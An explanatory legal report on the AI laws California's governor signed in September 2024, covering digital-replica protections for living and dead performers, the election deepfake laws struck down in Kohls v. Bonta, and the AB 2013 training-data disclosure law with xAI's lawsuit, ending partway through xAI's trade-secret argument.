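# The AI laws Governor Newsom signed in September 2024 alongside the SB 1047 veto

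## The September 2024 package and its two digital-replica laws

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of laws on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video resembling their training data. At the end of the month he vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent AI bill of the year. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* explains that the bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to follow safety and security protocols and to keep the ability to shut a model down. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), Newsom objected on September 29 that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operates in high-risk settings or uses sensitive data, and that it imposed "stringent standards to even the most basic functions"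 of a large system. He also faulted its focus on large models when small ones could pose similar risks, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety practices.

Newsom announced the signed bills alongside the veto and counted 17, though his list has 18. Four concern sexual deepfakes and AI-made child sexual abuse material. A deepfake is an image, audio or video made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Three bills concern elections, and two each concern digital replicas, transparency, health care and education. The last three cover privacy law, the legal definition of AI and the state government's own dealings with the technology.

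Six of the 18 laws are relevant to this report. Newsom signed four of them on September 17. AB 2602 and AB 1836 deal with digital replicas of performers, and AB 2655 and AB 2839 deal with election deepfakes. He signed SB 942, on marking AI-generated media, on September 19 and AB 2013, on disclosing training data, on September 28.

All six laws touch speech to some degree, so their survival depends partly on the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech because of its content, or compels someone to speak, a US court usually applies strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. The law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, requires only that the law directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than needed. A challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that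 blocks enforcement while the case is pending. A judge can grant summary judgment, a final ruling without trial, when the parties do not dispute the material facts.

### The actors' strike

The two replica laws grew out of the Hollywood strikes of 2023. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated likeness of an identifiable person's voice or appearance in work the person did not perform. SAG-AFTRA, the union of more than 150,000 film and television actors, feared that studios would scan its members and reuse the scans without further pay. The studios had proposed that performers consent to replicas at "initial employment", when an actor has the least power to refuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) recounts this history and quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Ash Kalra, who said that some contracts already granted full use of a performer's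 voice and likeness forever.

The strike ended in an agreement with rules on consent and payment for the use of AI, but it bound only the companies that signed it and covered only living performers. SAG-AFTRA then sponsored both bills, which in California means it was the outside group promoting them. AB 2602 extended the idea of informed consent to people working outside the union's agreements, and AB 1836 extended it to people who have died.

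### AB 2602: contracts for a living person's replica

AB 2602 added section 927 to the Labor Code, with effect from January 1, 2025. Under the text that Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* reproduces, a clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if it "meets all of the following conditions":

1. The clause allows the creation and use of a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
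2. The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended uses.
3. The person had no qualifying representation. A lawyer qualifies by negotiating the replica rights for the person, provided that the commercial terms are clear and conspicuous in a document the person signed or initialed. A union qualifies if it represents workers who do that kind of work and its collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

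A clause is unenforceable under this law only if it has all of these features. The law therefore doesn't void a clause with a specific description, even if the performer signed it without a lawyer or union, nor does it void a clause with no description if a qualifying lawyer or union represented the performer.

Many summaries turn this two-part test into two separate duties. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024) says that a contract "must include" the description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026), a legislative staff analysis of a later bill, wrongly joins the two defects with "or", which implies that either one would make a clause unenforceable. Kalra himself said that the bill would require informed consent "and proper representation". The law firm Skadden, in *California Enacts Host of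 AI-Related Bills Designed to Protect Individuals* (2024), and the Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* describe the test correctly. The mistake could harm a performer without a lawyer, who might sign a well-described clause believing it unenforceable.

For example, a voice actor with neither a lawyer nor a union contract might record the lead role in a video game under a contract that lets the studio create a replica of the actor's voice and use it "for any purpose". If the studio uses the replica in 2026 to voice a different character in a different game, it cannot enforce the clause for that performance, because the replica replaces work the actor would have done, the clause describes no particular use, and nobody represented the actor.

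If the clause had instead allowed the studio to generate further dialogue for the same character, in the same game and its expansions, for three years, that would very likely count as a reasonably specific description, although section 927 does not define the phrase. The clause would then be enforceable under section 927 even though the actor had no lawyer. The "any purpose" clause would also be enforceable under that section if a lawyer had negotiated it and the actor had initialed clear commercial terms.

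Under an exception to the second condition, a clause without a description remains enforceable if the uses are consistent with the terms of the service contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording. Patching a few lines of dialogue in the original game would probably qualify. A studio might argue that every use is consistent with the terms of an "any purpose" contract, but if a court agreed, the description requirement would have very little effect.

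Section 927 provides a modest remedy, with no fine or claim for damages. The studio loses its contractual permission for the replica, but the rest of the contract, including any promise of exclusivity, remains in force. If the studio uses the voice anyway, the actor has to sue on other grounds, such as the state's publicity law. However, the law can affect contracts signed before it took effect, because its start date applies to the performance rather than the contract. A clause from 2015 can be challenged if a company relies on it for a replica performance made in 2026.

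The final law omits two provisions from earlier drafts. The version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* also covered clauses that let a company train a generative AI system on a person's voice and likeness. A draft from April 2024, in Legiplex's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024), would have made companies notify people in writing, by February 2025, that such a clause was unenforceable. According to Skadden, the limit to performances from 2025 onward was a concession to studios that had at first opposed the bill. By the Senate hearing in July 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no letters against the bill, the Recording Industry Association of America supported it, and the Assembly had passed it 62 to 0. Work under the new SAG-AFTRA agreement could already satisfy the union route, so the law changed little for studios and probably matters most for non-union work.

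### AB 1836: replicas of the dead

AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, closed a gap that SAG-AFTRA had tried to close once before. Since 1984 California has given the heirs of famous people a right of publicity, which is control over the commercial use of a name, voice or likeness. The right covered merchandise and advertising but exempted films, television programs, music and other "expressive works", so a company could arguably put a computer-generated copy of a dead actor in a new film without permission.

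The earlier attempt came in 1999, after Fred Astaire's widow lost a lawsuit over dance-lesson videos that used clips from his films. She and the Screen Actors Guild sponsored a bill. One draft would have removed the exemption for works that altered a dead person's likeness with digital technology "now known or hereafter developed". Legislators removed this provision after the film studios called it too broad, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

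By 2024, for example, a media company had used AI, without the family's consent, to make an hour-long comedy special in the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. His estate sued, partly over his right of publicity. The company settled in April 2024 and took the special down, so no court decided whether the exemption would have protected it.

AB 1836 amended section 3344.1 of the Civil Code. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California AB 1836* (2024). Anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without prior consent owes the injured party $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The minimum for unauthorized merchandise and advertising is $750. A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at the time of death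 or because of it, so the family of a private person normally has no claim.

Consent comes from whoever holds the rights. A performer can transfer them by contract, trust or will. Otherwise they pass to the surviving spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are none of these. If the performer leaves no such relatives, the rights end. People holding more than half of the rights must agree to a replica. If an actor leaves a widow and two children, for example, the widow holds half and each child a quarter, so a license needs the agreement of the widow and at least one child.

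Protection lasts 70 years from death and extends to people who died before the law existed. James Dean, whom a production company cast as a digital replica in 2019, died in 1955, so his protection ran out in 2025. Carlin's lasts until 2078. Heirs cannot recover damages for any use that occurs before they register their claim with California's Secretary of State.

The exceptions are broad. No consent is necessary for a replica:

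- in connection with news, public affairs or sports coverage;
- for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody;
- that shows the person as himself or herself in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even a partly fictional one, unless the maker intends to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeeds;
- whose appearance is fleeting or incidental;
- in an advertisement for any of these works.

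A film about a dead singer's life could therefore include a replica of the singer on stage without the heirs' consent, but a thriller that cast the replica as a detective would need it.

AB 1836 left in place an older subdivision that limits liability under the section to uses in products, goods, services and advertising. A defendant could argue from this wording that a film role is none of these, though a court would probably resist a reading that left the new claim with no effect. The same subdivision confines the law to acts "occurring directly in this state", which may matter for videos made elsewhere.

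### The free-speech dispute over AB 1836

AB 2602 governs which contract terms a company can enforce against someone it has hired. AB 1836 restricts what people with no such contract can put in a film, and it drew far more opposition.

The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, argued that the bill had to pass strict scrutiny and would fail. It relied on *Sarver v. Chartier*, a 2016 case in which a soldier claimed that the film *The Hurt Locker* told his story without permission. The federal appeals court for California held that applying the publicity right to the film would violate the First Amendment. The association saw no compelling interest in shielding the dead from portrayal. A dead actor cannot lose work to a replica, as a living one can, and American law has long held that nobody can defame the dead.

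Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the soldier was a private person who had never built a commercially valuable persona. California courts use a different test for celebrities, from a 2001 case about Three Stooges T-shirts. Under that test, a work is protected if it transforms the likeness into something new rather than merely trading on it. Courts later refused to protect video games with lifelike avatars of the band No Doubt and of college athletes, because the avatars did exactly what the real people were famous for. The staff inferred from these cases that a typical claim over a replica would survive a constitutional challenge.

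That inference is strongest for a replica of a singer singing. It is weaker for films, where the celebrity may be one element of a long and original story. The staff themselves noted that courts have struggled to apply the test to films, and they called the application of old doctrine to the new technology "at best, uncertain". Bauer-Kahan and SAG-AFTRA argued more narrowly that a blanket exemption gave filmmakers more than the First Amendment requires, and that courts should be able to judge each case.

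The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the bill protected no living person, only those hoping to grow rich from the identities of the dead. SAG-AFTRA replied that families should be able to refuse on a performer's behalf, and that without the bill living workers would have to compete in a market full of "digital clones of the deceased". The second argument partly addresses the studios' point about employment, although it would equally justify limits on replicas that heirs had approved.

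In CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet warned that the words "makes available" might make an AI tool's developer liable whenever a user misused the tool. They asked that liability be limited to people who knew the heirs had not consented. A platform would be treated as knowing once it had received a proper notice and failed to act.

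In response, Bauer-Kahan narrowed the definition of a replica to highly realistic likenesses and added the list of exceptions. The exceptions at first applied only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". She removed that phrase after the studios complained that it forced a filmmaker to win the constitutional argument before an exception could help. She also rewrote the biographical exception to allow some fictionalization, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records. The technology companies did not get the knowledge requirement they wanted, so under the final text a person who distributes an unauthorized replica can be liable without knowing that consent was missing.

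### What has happened since

No court appears to have tested either law by December 2026, and there is no known enforcement action. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 1836* had identified no major lawsuit or constitutional challenge to that law as of May 9, 2026. A wiki is weak evidence that no case exists, and heirs who settle after a lawyer's letter leave no public record. Cases involving AB 2602 would be even harder to find, since the law would normally come up as a defense in a private contract dispute.

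The most obvious occasion to use AB 1836 came in late 2025, when users of OpenAI's video app Sora made many clips of dead celebrities. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. There is no known lawsuit invoking AB 1836 over such clips. A claim would have raised most of the open questions about the law: whether a clip was satire, whether the company as well as the user had "made available" the replica, and whether the relevant acts took place in California.

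Legislators have since passed related bills. Newsom vetoed SB 11, a 2025 bill on replicas of living people, because it required a consumer warning. Its successor, SB 1111, dropped the warning and passed the Senate 36 to 0. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill applies the publicity law for living people to digital replicas and makes it criminal false impersonation to use a replica with intent to impersonate someone. In the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom announced on September 30, 2026 that he had signed an update of the state's civil and criminal likeness laws. His description matches SB 1111. Two weeks earlier he had signed SB 1050, which requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect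 workers* (2026).

Congress has come close to a national rule without passing one. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness. The bill would also require online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to move her deepfake bill on the Senate floor on September 30, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

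## The election deepfake laws and the court rulings against them

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online as "Mr Reagan", uploaded a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". An AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice in the video calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X the same day, in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He promised to sign a bill within weeks.

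Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that they sued Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber minutes later. AB 2655 dates from February 2024, so Kohls's video did not inspire both laws, but it may have affected how AB 2839 treats satire. The institute claims that legislators, working with Newsom's office, replaced an outright exemption for satire and parody with a labeling rule.

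### What the two laws required

AB 2839 restricted people who distribute deceptive election media, while AB 2655 regulated the platforms that host it. Both laws applied to "materially deceptive content", meaning audio or visual media digitally created or modified so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record".

A fake of a candidate was covered if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of an elections official or elected official was covered if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. AB 2839 applied the same test to fakes of voting machines, ballots and polling places.

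The table draws on the court's 2024 order for AB 2839 and, for AB 2655, on Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a filing by the law's opponents that cites the statute section by section.

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Any person, committee or other entity distributing an election communication | Online platforms with at least 1 million California users in the past 12 months |
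| Main duty | Not to distribute covered content | To offer a way of reporting content, reply within 36 hours, and remove or label covered content within 72 hours |
| Mental state | Knowing distribution "with malice" | Knowledge that the reported content was covered, or reckless disregard of that fact |
| Period | 120 days before an election, plus 60 days after it for content not depicting candidates | Removal from 120 days before an election, labeling from six months before; both continued for 60 days after it for some content |
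| Satire and parody | Allowed with a label | Exempt |
| Who could sue | The government and anyone who received the content | Candidates and officials who had reported the content, and government lawyers |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and attorney's fees | Court orders only |

"Malice" in American speech law usually means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is. It does not require spite.

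Under AB 2655, a platform that received a report had to decide whether the person shown was a candidate, whether the person had said the words, whether the clip would do harm, and whether it was satire, which the law did not define. After removing a clip, the platform also had to remove any substantially similar copies it found or was told about. The law set no penalty for removing too much.

### Applying the label rule to Kohls's video

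If Kohls had reposted his video on October 1, 2024, AB 2839 would have been in effect for two weeks and the election would have been five weeks away. The malice requirement would probably not have protected him, because he knew that Harris had never spoken the words. A video in which a candidate calls herself incompetent could plausibly harm her prospects. He could have argued that no reasonable viewer would believe it, but if a court disagreed, any viewer could have sued him for damages.

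AB 2839 required satirical videos to display the statement "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in lettering at least as large as the largest other text in the video. The word "parody" in the title of Kohls's video would not have met this requirement, and a label of the required size would have covered the entire frame. He could have complied only by making the video almost unwatchable, and the supposed protection for satire became one of his main arguments against the law.

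### The first injunction

On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento issued a preliminary injunction against most of AB 2839, which had been in force for 15 days. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections and made the legality of that speech depend on whether it was true.

California mainly argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals but did not rule out punishing some lies that cause a "legally cognizable harm". The state argued that damage to election integrity was such a harm. Mendez replied that the harms in *Alvarez* were ones the law already recognized, such as those caused by invading someone's privacy or lying to government officials about official matters.

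He added that *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) protects even deliberate lies about the government. This part of his answer is less convincing because *Sullivan* lets an individual official recover damages for a defamatory statement made with malice, and AB 2839 also required malice.

His stronger point was that the law did not require actual harm, only that content be "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects or reduce confidence in an election result. He suggested that even an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might qualify.

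Mendez also held that the label was compelled speech. California wanted him to apply a more lenient test, but he thought a label that fills the screen would fail that test too. But he wrote that a sufficiently narrow labeling rule "could pass constitutional muster".

The order left in force one provision that neither side had specifically raised. It required audio-only material to carry a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. Mendez considered this reasonable on its face. The provision probably had little practical effect, because the disclosure was a condition for exemption from a prohibition the state could no longer enforce. California did not appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

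### AB 2655 and Section 230

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who shares such material, soon sued together as well. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble followed in November 2024, and Mendez had combined all the cases by the end of December (Pollard, 2025, *Kohls v. Bonta*). AB 2655's duties for platforms were due to begin on January 1, 2025, but the state agreed to a series of pauses in enforcement that lasted until the court ruled.

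The platforms had an argument that Kohls lacked, based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. This federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what its users post. If a user posts a libel on X, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws.

Mendez ruled for the platforms at a hearing on August 5, 2025. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's brief, he considered each of AB 2655's duties separately, reasoning that removing posts is a core activity of a publisher and that adding a label resembles editing. The brief says he also ruled against the reporting system because it existed to support removal and labeling, and because it conflicted with a second part of Section 230, which protects services that give people technical means to restrict access to material.

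He thought compliance would be "nearly impossible" in any case. The law covered at least 866 candidates in 2026 and perhaps hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide, and no platform could know what each of them had said. Rumble, whose staff review videos by hand, receives an average of 12,000 hours of new material a day.

The first version of the bill stated that it did not alter anyone's rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted that sentence in March 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee later predicted in its report that the bill would face a challenge based on Section 230.

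The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated August 20, permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. It also declared that applying AB 2655 to any similar service would violate Section 230, but the injunction protected only those two companies. Because Mendez decided the case under Section 230, a federal statute, he did not rule on the companies' First Amendment claims.

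Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert had brought only constitutional claims against AB 2655, and an injunction for X and Rumble would not stop YouTube or Facebook from removing the three plaintiffs' posts to comply with the law. The state resolved this by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing the law against any "interactive computer service", a category that includes Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In exchange, the three plaintiffs' constitutional claims stayed undecided. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment, so this wider protection depends on the Section 230 ruling surviving appeal.

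### The final ruling against AB 2839

AB 2839 regulated speakers, and here Mendez did decide the constitutional question. On August 29, 2025, he granted summary judgment to Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), identifies three kinds of discrimination in the law:

- **Content.** The law applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and ballots, and only to media that was deceptive.
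- **Viewpoint.** It punished fakes that could harm a candidate or weaken confidence in an election, but not fakes that did the opposite. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe was unlawful, while a fabricated video of the same candidate rescuing a child was not.
- **Speaker.** Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air deceptive content, if they added a disclaimer. Broadcasters and websites were also exempt from damages.

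The law's viewpoint discrimination was an especially serious problem. California argued that the court should uphold the law if its valid uses outweighed its invalid ones, since the state may punish deepfakes that are defamatory or fraudulent. Mendez answered that valid uses cannot justify upholding a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because it discriminates every time the state applies it.

The state also compared AB 2839 to long-accepted laws against defamation and fraud, but Mendez found the resemblance too weak. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury. In a defamation case, the person whose reputation suffered is the one who sues. AB 2839 required no actual injury and let almost anyone who saw a video sue, even over a repost. Mendez warned that this would invite malicious lawsuits.

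Mendez did agree with California that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and urged people not to vote. He also relied on the state's expert, who said that deepfakes can confuse voters, keep them from voting and reduce trust in the results.

The law failed because the state had not shown that narrower measures would be inadequate. Mendez wrote that California could instead punish only false speech that actually interferes with or intimidates voters. It could prohibit false statements about when, where and how to vote, or limit the right to sue to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. It could also fund public education and encourage fact-checking.

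The two sides' experts disagreed most sharply about fact-checking. California's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections to posts, and to Grok, a chatbot, as solutions already working at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs. The evidence he cited shows that such tools exist and are growing, but not that a correction reaches most viewers before they vote. Under strict scrutiny, however, the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and its evidence was limited. In its brief, Alliance Defending Freedom quotes the state's own expert as conceding that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers "is limited". Another of the plaintiffs' experts found that political deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects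 compared with false text.

The state's position on satire was hard to maintain. In 2024 the state had told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. It later argued to the same court that the plaintiffs' videos were outside the law because parody does not pretend to be authentic. When Mendez asked at the August hearing whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position.

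Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He also found the question of what might harm a candidate's "electoral prospects" too subjective. For example, a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else.

California compared its required disclaimer to the disclosures that campaign-finance law requires of political advertisers, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state then offered to drop the font-size rule. He replied that this would leave a duty to label satire but no such duty for fakes seriously intended to deceive. For a similar reason, he struck down the audio disclosure requirement he had left in place in 2024, because it applied to candidates portraying themselves.

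### The appeal and the rules for the 2026 campaign

California appealed on September 19, 2025, to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The appeal appears to concern only AB 2655, because every issue listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief is about that law. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate the law. The platforms and the satirists replied on March 11. X Corp.'s lawyers at Cahill (2026) relied on both parts of Section 230 that Mendez had applied. No decision is known as of December 2026.

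According to its opponents, California argues that AB 2655 might cover some platforms that do not moderate content at all, so the law's duties do not depend on a platform acting as a publisher. The opponents respond that the state has not named such a platform, and that X and Rumble both moderate. They say California also argues that Section 230 protects editorial choices, whereas AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice about content that must come down. That argument is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent, which holds that making a company liable for failing to remove a post treats it as the publisher.

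Third, and more persuasively, the state argues that platforms need not monitor posts, because they have to act only on reports. Even the duty to remove copies applies only once a platform discovers them or someone alerts it. But a platform would still have to examine and judge every reported post, and the Ninth Circuit has counted vetting users' posts as publishing.

If California wins, AB 2655 will still face the First Amendment claims that Mendez did not decide. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the state has conceded that strict scrutiny applies to those claims. Mendez ruled that AB 2839 failed that test.

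As a result, neither law helped candidates much in the 2026 campaign. The state could not enforce AB 2655 against the major platforms, which followed their own policies on deepfakes. The 2024 injunction had stopped the state from enforcing most of AB 2839 against anyone, but the final one protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. It also binds state officials, not the private viewers and candidates whom the law allows to sue. Someone else who posted a deepfake could still have faced such a suit. Mendez's opinion would have given that person a strong defense, although it does not bind other courts. Candidates could also sue for defamation.

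The plaintiffs did not challenge AB 2355, the third election law in the September 2024 package. It requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered their advertisements, and the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, enforces it. AB 2355 stands a better chance in court than AB 2839 because it bans nothing, does not require a platform or a judge to decide whether an ad is deceptive, and is much closer to ordinary campaign-finance disclosure. A court could still strike it down, because Mendez wrote that strict scrutiny would apply to AB 2839's label even if the campaign-finance comparison were sound. AB 2355 covers only committees, so it would not have required a label on a video that Kohls made on his own.

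## The training-data disclosure law and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 requires companies to publish a description of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill in January 2024. The California Labor Federation and Transparency Coalition.AI supported it, while business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The courts have so far left the law in force.

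### Who must disclose, and when

The law added sections 3110 and 3111 to the Civil Code. It defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so the law does not cover tools made only for them. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

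A substantial modification is any update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can qualify. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) therefore warns companies that adapt other developers' models to check whether the law covers them.

A small firm that fine-tunes a free model on court filings and sells the resulting chatbot to Californians would have to describe the filings. The law is less clear about whether the firm must also describe the original model's training data, which it may know nothing about. The disclosure duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, but the required summary covers datasets "used in the development" of it.

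The first deadline was January 1, 2026. Since then, a developer must post its documentation before making a new or substantially modified system available to Californians, whether free or paid. The law also covers systems released on or after January 1, 2022, so a company may have to describe data it gathered years before the law existed.

The law exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity. A general chatbot that also detects cyberattacks would not qualify.

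### The twelve topics

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The law lists twelve topics for it, which fall into four groups:

- Origin and rights: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent or are entirely in the public domain.
- Contents: the number of data points, the types of data points, whether there is personal information, and whether there is aggregate consumer information.
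- Use: how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated to resemble a real sample.
- Timing: when the developer collected the data, including whether collection continues, and when it first used them.

Developers may give the number of data points as a general range and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. The listed topics are a minimum, because the law introduces them with "including, but not limited to".

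The law does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", according to the law firm ECJ. Legislators adopted the looser phrase "high-level summary" partly because a developer's selection of datasets might be a trade secret. ECJ nevertheless argues that one collective summary of all the datasets may conflict with the law's purpose and text. Readers would learn very little from a list of sources that doesn't indicate who supplied what.

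AB 2013 also names no penalty. The state is expected to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful" business practice and so lets government lawyers sue over violations of other statutes. They can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue under the same law only after losing money or property because of the violation, and an artist would struggle to prove that a developer's failure to post a disclosure caused such a loss. An Assembly committee identified this route while the bill was pending, and the state Justice Department later requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, Popular AI reports. As of January 2026, the Attorney General had issued no guidance and begun no enforcement, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).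 No enforcement action since then is known.

### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists the company's data sources by category: publicly available data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens" (the short pieces of text that a model processes), which could mean two trillion or several hundred trillion. It also confirms the use of synthetic data. OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, according to Popular AI.

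The page describes OpenAI's systems together, although section 3111 requires documentation whenever a developer releases a new system. OpenAI can evidently be more specific, since its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the European Union's AI Act, covers a single model and describes the types and quantities of its training data.

xAI posted its disclosure on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. It too describes its sources in broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. A category like "third-party material" does not identify an owner, and it leaves open whether xAI paid for the material. xAI called this a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets, but argued that the law demands more.

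Anthropic's disclosure is also general, though Sokhansanj considers OpenAI's vaguer. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies stopped well short of detailing particular datasets. According to Goodwin, other developers were waiting for these first disclosures and will probably imitate them.

An illustrator who has posted drawings on a public website since 2020 can't learn from OpenAI's page whether the company used them. The page shows that OpenAI trains on publicly available data and was collecting it during those years, so the drawings might be in its datasets, but nothing in AB 2013 entitles the illustrator to an answer about a particular work. The copyright question doesn't help much either, because any developer that trains on a large part of the internet will have to answer that its data include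 copyrighted works, whether or not it copied these drawings.

A named dataset would be more useful because the illustrator could search it if it were public. Otherwise, the usual way to find out whether a dataset contains a work is to sue for copyright infringement and demand the company's records. Legislators have considered requiring more disclosure. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told a California legislative panel that developers should not have to tell copyright holders whether a training set contains their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

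### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, filed *xAI v. Bonta* on December 29, 2025, in the federal court for the Central District of California. It asked for a preliminary injunction in January. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused, although he first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue. xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require, and the state would not promise to leave it alone. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes this as the one point that xAI won.

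The company's first claim rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property under the clause. Information generally counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

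In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily to find good sources that competitors are not using. It says publication would destroy the secret and give rivals a "roadmap". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports an example from xAI's complaint, which said that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and vice versa.

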